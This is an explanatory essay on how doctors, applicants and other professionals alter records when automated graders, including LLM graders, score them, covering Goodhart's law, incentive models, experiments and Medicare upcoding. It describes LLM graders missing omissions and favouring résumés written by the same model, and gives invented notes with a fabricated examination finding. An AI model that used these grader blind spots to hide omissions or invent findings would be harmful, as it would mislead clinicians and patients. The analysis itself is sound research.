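# Professionals writing to satisfy automated graders instead of recording what happened

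## Records, automated graders and Goodhart's law

Doctors, company lawyers, call-centre staff and many other professionals write down what they saw, did and decided. Software now scores a good deal of this writing for payment, quality checks or compliance with rules. People who know that the score matters and have some idea of what raises it may change how they write. These changes sometimes improve the account of what happened, but sometimes they raise the score while making the account worse.

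When a patient comes into hospital in the evening, a junior doctor writes a note. The doctor who takes over at night uses it to find out what the patient complained of, what the first doctor suspected and what nobody has checked yet. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has graded such notes with machine-learning models since 2021, and its dashboards track how well they meet the "5 Cs": completeness, conciseness, contingency planning, correctness and clinical assessment. A note can both help the night doctor and earn a good grade, but problems start when a sentence does only one of these.

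A record is a text or code in which a professional states what they saw, did or decided, such as a clinical note, a billing code, a compliance report or a paragraph in a company's annual filing. An automated grader is software that takes a record and returns a score. Here, a score can be a number, a flag that sends a claim to an auditor, or the payment level that goes with a billing code.

Record drift is a change that a grader causes in the content of records, without any matching change in the events recorded. Suppose doctors on a ward have always considered a second possible diagnosis, but only start writing it down in the month a dashboard arrives. Their notes have drifted, in this case for the better. The term is neutral, unlike "gaming", which implies wrongdoing because it means raising a score without improving what the score stands for.

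### How software arrives at a score

The simplest graders apply fixed rules. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025), Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues built one for admission notes written by residents (doctors in specialist training) at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. Clinicians first rated the notes by hand, including the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms), which they scored from 0 to 2. The software then reproduced that score in two steps. A language-processing component trained on examples picked out the names of diagnoses and the phrases that rank them. A rule then turned the counts into a score of 0 for fewer than two different diagnoses, 2 for two diagnoses plus explicit ranking, and 1 for everything else.

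A trained scoring model learns from records that people have already scored, picking up whatever features of the text go along with high marks. It contains no rule that anyone could read. Schaye and colleagues also built a model of this kind from NYUTron, which had already been trained on 7.25 million clinical notes. They call NYUTron a large language model (LLM), the usual name for an AI model that learns to predict text and can often write, edit and grade prose. In this study, however, it only sorted notes into score classes, without giving reasons.

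On 155 later notes from New York, NYUTron reached an AUROC of 0.87 for notes that clinicians had scored 0 and 0.89 for notes they had scored 2. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random note from the right class above a random note from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the middle score, NYUTron had reached only 0.57 on the earlier notes, so the researchers gave a 1 to any note that the models for the other two scores had not labeled 0 or 2. In Cincinnati, the plain rule did better on diagnoses than the trained model the researchers tried there.

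To use an LLM as a grader, someone writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the record and asks for a mark, without needing hand-built rules or scored examples. NYU Langone tried GPT-4 as a grader to add written comments to the bare grades from its older model, and reported that LLMs could assess the 5 Cs across medical specialties without special training in each. Outside medicine, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 LLMs as quality graders on 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts. It measured how often a verdict flipped when a detail such as the agent's identity changed and everything else stayed the same. It did not examine how agents respond to the grading.

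Automated graders are appealing partly because they are cheap. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) needed grades for a few thousand image captions. ChatGPT graded them all for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. When one prompt covered three criteria, ChatGPT sometimes gave several of them the same mark and justification, so the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each.

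### The text and the event

Most graders have only the text as input. The rule for admission notes counts the diagnoses on the page and does not distinguish a doctor who weighed two diagnoses from one who typed the second out of habit, so it rewards a sign of good reasoning. The sign may be quite a good one, and it comes from a rating tool that clinicians had already validated. A senior doctor who reads the same note has the same problem to some extent, but can also ask the author or see the patient.

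In a call centre, the grading software may have a transcript of the whole call, which is close to being the event itself, so an agent who wants a better score has to change what happens on the call. With medical notes, a grader that has the transcript can still miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM graders that check the output of ambient scribes, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. The study gave graders the transcript along with pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed, and measured how often the flawed note scored lower, where chance would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

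Changing the wording and having graders vote did not fix this. Graders did better when they first listed the facts that the transcript establishes, then checked whether the note contained each one. The study concerns notes drafted by software, but the weakness matters for human writers too. When the graders judged single notes, none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones, so a writer who leaves out an awkward fact probably runs little extra risk of being flagged by such a grader.

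### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper called "Problems of Monetary Management" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. The new doctrine then was to steer the economy by targets for the money supply. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he described this as a throwaway remark.

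Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The same applies to records. Suppose that, before anyone counted diagnoses, doctors who listed and ranked two of them reasoned better than the rest. Once a score depends on listing two diagnoses, doctors who reason no better than before start listing two as well, and readers can infer less about a doctor's reasoning from the list.

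The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, and early versions of it go back to 1969. Campbell's law, as he put it in the 1970s, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure they face to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it measures.

Campbell gives the example of police departments that officials judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some police did not record citizens' complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the case. This was hard to check because nobody kept an independent record of the complaints. Bargaining over sentences also changed, so that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, in many cases probably including some that the burglar had not committed.

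The sentence that people now usually quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the audit of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong for most graded records, because a score can lose some of its information and keep the rest.

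In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant say that a metric can at first be useful for improving a system, but fails when people optimise for it so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. They also argue that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures. A modest version of the law is enough for graded records: a measure becomes less informative once people gain by raising it, though how much less varies from case to case.

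### Three ways to raise a score

In an invented case, a woman comes to hospital with chest pain that began after she lifted some boxes. The spot hurts when the doctor presses on it, and her heart tracing (ECG) is normal. She mentions that she was out of breath on the stairs last week, which the doctor cannot explain. The doctor thinks a strained muscle is most likely and a heart attack less likely. The doctor does not think of a blood clot in the lung and does not check her legs for swelling, which might point to one.

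Here are four notes the doctor could write, with the score each would get from the rule that counts and ranks diagnoses.

| Version | Note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Chest pain after lifting boxes, sore to touch. ECG normal. Breathless on stairs last week, unexplained. Muscle strain. | 0 |
| Fuller recording | Chest pain after lifting boxes, sore to touch. ECG normal. Breathless on stairs last week, unexplained. Muscle strain most likely, heart attack less likely. | 2 |
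| Selective wording | Chest pain after lifting boxes, sore to touch. ECG normal. Muscle strain most likely, heart attack less likely. | 2 |
| False recording | Chest pain after lifting boxes, sore to touch. ECG normal. Breathless on stairs last week, no leg swelling. Muscle strain most likely, lung clot unlikely. | 2 |

A doctor who records more fully adds something true that they had in mind but hadn't written down. This helps the night doctor, and the higher score is deserved.

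Every statement in the selective version is still true, but it omits the breathlessness, which made the ranking look doubtful because a strained muscle does not explain it. The night doctor therefore doesn't see the one fact that should have prompted another look. The omission loses no points under this rule, and an LLM grader that rewards a coherent explanation might even score the tidier text higher.

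The false version describes an examination that never took place and a judgement the doctor never made. It may also do the most harm, because a colleague who reads "no leg swelling" has a reason not to check for it.

These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. Every note leaves things out, and whether an omission misleads depends on what the next reader needs. "No leg swelling" might be based on the patient saying she had noticed none, in which case it would be loosely worded but perhaps not invented.

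The score cannot distinguish the last three notes because the rule uses only their text, and all three contain what it counts. They differ in how they relate to what happened in the hospital that evening, which the rule does not take into account. A better grader's scores could match accuracy more closely, but any grader that works from the note alone must give identically worded sentences the same mark, even if one is true and the other false. Telling them apart requires another source, such as a recording, a second observer or the patient's later course.

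Averages have the same limit, and they may also reflect real changes in care. A doctor who knows that the software counts diagnoses may stop to think of a second one, and then go and look at the legs. That is better medicine rather than record drift, because the event itself has changed. NYU Langone reported improvements of up to 45 percent in clinical assessment and reasoning, as shown in its notes, in a programme that combined AI feedback with dashboards and other safety work. That percentage could reflect any mixture of better thinking, fuller writing about thinking that went on anyway, and changes in phrasing.

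### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on how people write for a grader comes from payment rules and older rule-based software, with hospital billing as the main case. It shows what happens when writers know which words a rule rewards. Writers usually have no such rule for an LLM grader, so they have to guess what raises the score, and lessons from billing may not transfer in detail. Direct studies of LLM graders at work are few and recent.

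Almog and colleagues ran one of the most direct experiments on writing for an LLM, although their 208 participants were online workers, not professionals keeping records. In November 2024, each participant wrote captions for 20 images and earned a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its image. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the other half knew that a person would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average against 229), spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94) and pasted text into about twice as many (20.1 percent against 10.4).

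ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 points out of 9 to captions by people who expected it to grade them, and 6.32 to captions by people who expected a human grader. Human graders slightly preferred the ChatGPT group's captions, 5.07 to 4.97, but they also rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. At equal length, both kinds of grader scored the ChatGPT group lower. So expecting ChatGPT as the grader changed the writing without raising ChatGPT's scores, which looks more like lower effort than successful gaming. The researchers suggest that people care more about a human's approval, and participants with a human grader did report that a high score would make them happier.

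*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) gives clearer evidence that people adapt to their guesses about a grader. In twelve studies with 13,342 people, those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical, apparently because they believed that AI gives more weight to analysis than to intuition. In one field test, freelancers applying for a real job rated themselves on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical. They averaged 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human one. The difference was small, and assignment to the two advertisements was not reliably random, but controlled experiments found an effect in the same direction. The applicants' belief about the software may well be wrong. They were also describing themselves, not a patient or customer whose account they could misreport.

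Projects like the one in New York and Cincinnati could produce evidence from working doctors. Schaye and colleagues intend their graders for feedback, not high-stakes decisions. They plan to give residents dashboards showing targets and the percentage of their notes that earn the top score, and then to measure how the notes change.

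## Why writers change what they record when a machine scores it

Professionals usually have their own reasons to write a good record, but limited time to write it. A score gives them another reason to write, but it may reward things that don't help the reader. A small model with invented numbers shows when the score leaves the useful part of a record unchanged and when it displaces that part.

### A writer with five hours

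A writer has T = 5 hours for a batch of records. The hours spent on substance, x, go into finding out what happened and writing down what the next reader needs. The hours spent on surface features, g, go into things that the grader counts but that tell the reader nothing, such as stock phrases or a second diagnosis typed out of habit. The grader cannot fully separate the two, and its score is

S = x + wg

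An hour of substance therefore earns one point, and an hour of surface work earns w points.

The writer gains b for each point, which could stand for a bonus or for fewer questions from a manager. The writer also gains v for each unit of substance, whatever the score, because a doctor does not want to mislead a colleague and may one day have to defend the note in court. Both kinds of work are tiring, and each further hour is more tiring than the last. The costs are 2x² for substance, which is hard work, and g²/2 for surface features, which are easier. So the writer chooses x and g to make

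b(x + wg) + vx − 2x² − g²/2

as large as possible, with x + g no more than 5.

Suppose that v = 20 and w = 2. If nobody rewards the score (b = 0), surface work takes effort and gains the writer nothing, so g = 0. A little more substance adds benefit at a rate of 20 per hour and effort at a rate of 4x per hour (the slope of 2x²). The two rates are equal at x = 5, so the writer works five hours, all on substance, and the score is 5.

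Now suppose the employer pays b = 5 per point. An hour of substance brings 25, of which 20 is for its own sake and 5 comes through the score, while an hour of surface work brings 10. But the fifth hour of substance is much more tiring than the first hour of surface work, so the writer moves time from substance to surface work until another minute is worth the same in either, which is when 25 − 4x = 10 − g. Since x + g = 5, x = 4 and g = 1, and the score is 4 + (2 × 1) = 6.

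The score has risen by 20 percent, while substance has fallen by 20 percent. A manager who looks only at the dashboard sees an improvement. This happens even though the writer values an hour of substantive work, for its own sake, at twice the reward for an hour of surface work.

With T = 5 and v = 20, the same calculation for any b, and for any w of at least 1, gives

x = 5 − b(w − 1)/5 and S = 5 + b(w − 1)²/5

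until substance reaches zero.

| Reward per point (b) | Points per surface hour (w) | Substance (x) | Surface (g) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 or less | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Writers reduce substance only if w is greater than 1. When w is below 1, an hour of surface work earns fewer points than the hour of substance it would replace, and when w is exactly 1, it earns the same, so the writer has no reason to switch in either case. When w is above 1, a bigger reward always reduces substance and raises the score. At b = 25, the score has doubled and no substance is left.

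This result depends on time being short. Without a reward, the same writer would stop after five hours of work on substance, even with more time available. Given ten hours, b = 5 and w = 2, the writer spends five hours on substance and five on surface work, so the reader loses nothing. Given fifteen hours, the writer spends six on substance. A doctor who finishes notes at the end of a shift is probably closer to the five-hour case.

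Surface work in the model can be harmless padding, omission or invention, and these take very different amounts of time. Typing "no leg swelling" takes seconds, while examining a patient's legs takes minutes, so w, measured per hour, can be very large for an invented finding. Only conscience and the risk of discovery keep a writer from inventing findings, and a smooth function like g²/2 describes those restraints poorly.

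### Work that the employer cannot measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how workers divide their effort among tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Teachers have also cheated. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

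In their theory, a reward for basic skills does more harm when the two kinds of teaching compete for the same effort. The best reward is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more basic-skills teaching and a little more higher-level teaching. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and C₂₂ measures how quickly higher-level teaching becomes more tiring. If the two compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks, possibly to below zero. If teaching basic skills makes the other kind easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward grows.

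Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder does not mind how to split those hours and follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed better for the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends no time on detail.

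The five-hour writer reacts less sharply, because v keeps some substance in the record. Even so, when w is above 1, an employer who wants only substance does best with b = 0. This result depends on the writer caring about the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume, in a footnote, that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay.

A writer with v = 0 does nothing without a reward. At b = 2 and w = 2, this writer spends half an hour on substance and four hours on surface features. At b = 5, all five hours go into surface features. A small reward therefore gets more substance from this writer than either no reward or a larger one.

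### Gaming a published rule

Computer scientists have studied the same conflict from the grader designer's side. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features before Jury applies it. Acceptance counts as +1 for Contestant and rejection as −1, and changing features subtracts an amount that depends on the change. A rejected Contestant therefore makes a change whenever one that wins acceptance subtracts less than 2. Jury aims to reach the decision that Contestant's original features deserved.

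One example starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school admits children on this basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that books are expensive enough that parents will buy at most 49 to get a child admitted to a school. The school wants families who really own more than 100. If it sets the bar at 101, a family with 52 books can reach it. If it sets the bar at 150, only families who started with more than 100 will reach it, so the school admits the families it wants. But a family with 101 well-read books must now buy 49 more. In the same way, once some doctors pad their notes and the standard rises to allow for it, a doctor whose plain notes were good enough may have to pad them too.

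A cut-off also affects which writers change what they record. Those well above it have no need to, and those far below it can't change enough to reach it, so gaming should be most common among those just short of it. When the reward rises with every point, as it does for S in the five-hour model, the incentive to game the score is spread more evenly among writers.

To choose a good threshold, Jury has to know how much it costs people to change what it scores. For a broad family of costs that includes the book example, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that can get as close as Jury wants to the best possible accuracy. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were wrong.

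For general cost functions, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve, in every case unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same.

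Hardt and colleagues do not think that keeping scoring rules secret reliably prevents gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

### When a grader produces real effort

Hardt and colleagues treat every change Contestant makes as a nuisance to Jury, but a school might be delighted if parents bought books and the children read them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) asks when a scoring rule can get people to put in the effort the evaluator wants.

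In one example, a class has a test and homework, and the teacher sees only the two marks. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If only the test counted, the student would gain more by cheating than by studying. If the two marks are added together with equal weight, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

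Whether study is worthwhile depends on how long the student would need to get the same marks by cheating and copying. Matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is faster. If an hour of study added only 1 to each mark, 20 minutes each of cheating and copying would match it. The student could use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further, so no choice of weights would make study worthwhile.

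Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if other actions can earn the same marks as the wanted work in less time, no scoring rule that rewards higher marks will lead people to do any of that work. They also prove that when no such shortcut exists, some weighted sum of the marks will lead people to spend all their time on the wanted work.

For the five-hour writer, this gives the earlier condition again. An hour of surface work earns w points, so replacing an hour of substance takes 1/w hours, which is less than an hour exactly when w exceeds 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent cares only about the score and would abandon substance completely, while the writer with v = 20 keeps four hours of it. Grouping scores into bands or rescaling them nonlinearly would not change how much surface work it takes to replace an hour of substance. A second measure that rises with substance but not with surface work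 could help, such as how rarely the night doctor has to phone about something missing from the note.

Education researchers had drawn similar distinctions without using algebra. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz, who sorts teachers' test preparation into seven types: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes testing want to see only the first three, but any of the seven could raise scores.

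*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) presents a strategic-classification model in which people can choose between manipulation and real improvement. In its simulations, a fairness rule that equalizes decision rates can still weaken disadvantaged groups' incentive to improve if the firm adds it without considering how people will respond. A firm that anticipates the response can satisfy the same rule without weakening that incentive.

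### What people think an AI grader wants

Much of this theory assumes that people know how the score works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who may not fully understand the classifier, or what causes the features it uses. People whose work is scored by an LLM are usually in that position.

In the first controlled experiment by Goergen and colleagues, 513 participants imagined applying to a fictitious college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached an unspecified task. On seven-point scales, the AI group described their approach as more analytical than the human group did (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Participants also thought an AI would put more weight on analysis than a human assessor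 would (5.79 against 4.19), and this belief accounted for part of the difference in their self-descriptions.

The effect was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, among 1,166 people chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. It was stronger among younger people but did not vary reliably with knowledge of AI, attitudes toward AI or experience of applying for jobs.

Another experiment included people who expected no assessment, as a rough guide to how people normally describe themselves. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. So a human assessor also changes what people say about themselves, but less than half as much as an AI does.

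In this experiment, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and many had a different assessor the second time. The researchers then imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. They found that 27 percent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Real employers rarely select on one self-rating, and some people presumably crossed the line because answers vary from day to day. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs. The result fits the theory of cut-offs, because an average shift of less than half a point can move many people across a line.

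In the later experiments, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. In the first of these experiments, the ranking actually helped decide who could join a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10, for the most analytical self-description possible, and 26, for the least. The table shows the median totals.

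| People | AI assessor | Human assessor | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | AI, after considering that their expectations might be wrong: 20 |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | AI, after giving a reason why it might value intuition: 21 |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | AI first, with a human making the final decision: 19 |

The differences between the AI and human groups are small (effect sizes of r = 0.06 to 0.15), but they appear every time. The extra conditions are more informative because they changed only the participants' beliefs about the algorithm. When people first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they wrote down why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did.

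The writing exercises weaken this evidence because they led many people to drop out. In the study where the effect disappeared, 196 people dropped out of the group with the exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups. In the study where the effect reversed, 144 dropped out, compared with 31 and 34. Those who stayed may have been more patient or thoughtful than those who left. A promise that a human would make the final decision, which involved no writing exercise, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

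### When the guess is wrong

In the five-hour model, the writer acts on a guess about w, but the grader applies the true value. Suppose the writer believes that w = 2 when it is really 0.5. At b = 5, the writer still moves an hour from substance to surface work, ending with x = 4 and g = 1. Substance falls by 20 percent, as before, but the score is now 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 the writer would have earned by ignoring the grader.

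The reverse mistake doesn't harm the reader. A writer who thinks w is below 1 when it is really 2 doesn't change the record and misses some easy points. Records can therefore stay sound under a badly designed grader as long as nobody discovers its weakness.

Participants in the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues may have guessed wrong about what human graders reward. They wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for a human grader. The instructions listed three criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate), each worth up to 3 points, and mentioned length only to set a range of 150 to 400 characters. The researchers suspect that participants thought a human would prefer shorter, more polished captions. But an extra 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point out of 9 from the human graders and only 0.5 from ChatGPT.

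Captions written for ChatGPT were longer than the other group's by 28 percent of a standard deviation. At equal length, they scored lower by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the prompt. These results suggest that the ChatGPT group produced more work of lower quality.

Expecting ChatGPT also changed how long the captions were, which complicates the comparison. People who notice more in a picture tend to write more about it, so comparing captions of equal length removes part of what makes some captions better.

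The human graders slightly preferred the ChatGPT group's captions overall because they liked pasted text and that group had more of it. When the researchers looked at pasted and typed captions separately, the human graders no longer gave the two groups reliably different marks, but ChatGPT still favored captions written for a human. The gap in writing time also disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting, so the ChatGPT group probably saved time by copying text from elsewhere, not by typing carelessly. Some of that text may have come from ChatGPT itself. Asked directly, 13 of the 208 participants said they had used such a tool. When the researchers offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, 29 said it would.

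The design does rule out the explanation that people thought ChatGPT would grade more leniently. Bonuses depended on rank, so a generous grader would not have made them easier to win. But changing the grader may alter v as well as the guess about w. If people care more about a human's approval than an AI's, a writer with an AI grader has less reason to spend time on substance.

A surface feature that few people would guess can improve an applicant's chances. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* simulated recruitment in 24 occupations with LLMs as evaluators, and found that candidates who used the same LLM as the evaluator were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. An applicant who tried to sound analytical would have been changing the wrong feature. Having the right model write the résumé takes almost no time,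 so w is very high for anyone who knows about the effect.

### Results that point the other way

Not every study finds that people write differently for an AI. For the conference poster *Undergraduates’ Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader*, Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 110 students complete a short task based on an essay from the ACT, a US college admissions test. Some thought an AI would grade it and others thought a human would. Coders found no difference between the two groups in ideas, development, organization or language.

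This is weak evidence against an effect of the size that the larger experiments report. Goergen and colleagues calculated that they needed 506 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. With 110 people in two equal groups, the difference would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The poster makes a dramatic change in students' writing unlikely, at least in a short exercise. It also measured different things from the caption experiment, which found its clearest differences in length and pasting. Students who know which features an essay-scoring program counts might behave differently.

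A separate dispute is whether these changes make scores less useful. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article for managers, Goergen and colleagues warn that companies may measure what candidates think AI values. They fear that applicants will look alike, and that firms will miss creative or emotionally intelligent people who present themselves as analytical. Their experiments show that candidates change how they present themselves, but the researchers did not follow any of them into a job.

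For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues studied real applicants by advertising jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They received 3,296 applications. Most applicants were invited to record answers to set interview questions, and learned at random whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate them. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

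Both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the completed interviews, whatever the applicants had heard. The AI used only transcripts. Its scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who, a year later, had a new job or role, who had moved out of unemployment and who held a senior position.

So whatever applicants did to please an AI did not make its scores useless, which counts against assuming that a score loses its value as soon as people know a machine produces it. The comparison does not show that their attempts were harmless, because it mixes people who expected an AI with people who expected a human. The scores might have predicted even better if nobody had adapted. Getting a job is also an imperfect sign of ability, since someone who presents well to software may present well to the next employer.

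### Applicants, students and online workers as stand-ins for professionals

Most participants in these experiments were online workers recruited through Prolific. Like doctors or compliance staff, they had something to gain from a score and had to guess how to get it. The closest thing to evidence from ordinary job applicants is a survey by Goergen and colleagues of 1,421 people who had taken a company's game-based recruitment test. Those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12, and these self-reports may be inaccurate.

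Professionals probably care more than online workers about the substance of what they write. A caption writer loses little if a caption is dull, while a doctor who writes a poor record may harm a patient and a company lawyer who does so may face a regulator. In the five-hour model with b = 5 and w = 2, a writer with v = 20 gives up one hour of substance, and a writer with v = 0 spends no time on it. Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate how much substance professionals would give up.

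Professionals also have far more opportunity to learn what raises their scores. The caption writers worked for a little over an hour and had no chance to adjust to their grades. A doctor with a dashboard sees scores month after month, compares them with colleagues' scores, and may have an employer who explains how to raise them. The doctor's guess about w should become more accurate over time, and the gaming more effective. Short experiments may therefore understate how well professionals could game the same grader after a year.

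The tasks also differ. A job applicant who claims to be analytical can exaggerate without saying anything plainly false, because the trait has no clear true value. A caption is closer to a professional record because other people can check what it describes. But Almog and colleagues' graders could see the picture, so a writer who invented a detail could lose points for accuracy. Software that grades a medical note usually cannot observe the patient, so inventing details is safer for the writer than it was in the experiment.

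Studies of other kinds of monitoring suggest that people respond strategically at work too. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI review changed the number and kind of mistakes professional tennis umpires made. They also cite a field experiment in which call-center workers' responses to monitoring fitted a model of "rational cheaters", who weigh the gain from cheating against the risk. These findings come from people doing their real jobs, but they concern how people behaved rather than what they wrote down.

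## How billing rules shaped medical records before AI

Long before language models could grade a note, fixed rules determined how much American hospitals and doctors were paid based on their medical records. The government publishes these rules, and hospitals and doctors had years to learn them, with large sums at stake.

### From a note to a payment

Medicare, the US government's insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays most hospitals a fixed price per stay. The price depends on standard codes for the patient's conditions and procedures, which a coder assigns from the doctor's notes after the patient goes home. One code is the principal diagnosis, the main problem that required hospital care. The hospital can add up to 24 secondary diagnoses, according to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide by the commission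 that advises Congress on Medicare.

Medical coders work from what the doctor wrote. If the notes give a low oxygen reading but no diagnosis, the coder cannot add one, though the hospital can write to the doctor to ask about it.

Software called a grouper then applies published rules to the codes and puts the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each DRG has a weight, which reflects how costly its patients usually are, and the basic payment is

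payment = base rate × weight

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a summary by the hospital association IHA lists base rates of $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital costs. A stay with a weight of 1 therefore brings in about $7,389, and one with a weight of 2 brings in twice as much, before adjustments for local wages and other factors.

Most kinds of hospital stay have two or three DRGs, and the secondary diagnoses determine which one applies. The pneumonia payments below come from *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19*, a 2021 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The rates have changed since, but the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, still splits pneumonia stays the same way.

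| Secondary diagnoses | DRG | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 195 | $4,175 |
| At least one minor complication | 194 | $5,691 |
| At least one major complication | 193 | $8,505 |

Suppose a man comes to hospital with pneumonia and a low oxygen level, and a nurse gives him oxygen. If the doctor writes "pneumonia, low oxygen, better on oxygen", the coder records no complication and the hospital receives $4,175. If the doctor writes "pneumonia with acute respiratory failure", the coder can add a major complication, which raises the payment for the same stay to $8,505.

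Those words may well be true. Doctors diagnose respiratory failure from blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and how hard the patient is working to breathe, and some cases are borderline. The second note is the fuller record if the man had respiratory failure, but if he did not, it leads to upcoding, billing a more severe code than the facts support. The grouper assigns the same DRG either way.

The most serious secondary diagnosis sets the level for the whole stay, so a second major complication usually does not raise it. The incentive to record another diagnosis is therefore strongest for patients who are one diagnosis short of a higher level, as the theory of cut-offs predicts.

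### More patients at the highest severity

From 2014 to 2019, the number of Medicare stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 percent, while the number at every other level fell. HHS OIG doubted that patients had become sicker, because sicker people usually stay longer and the average stay at the highest level fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days. The average also fell at the medium level, from 4.7 to 4.3 days, and at the low level, from 3.3 to 3.0, but the average for all stays fell only from 5.1 to 4.9.

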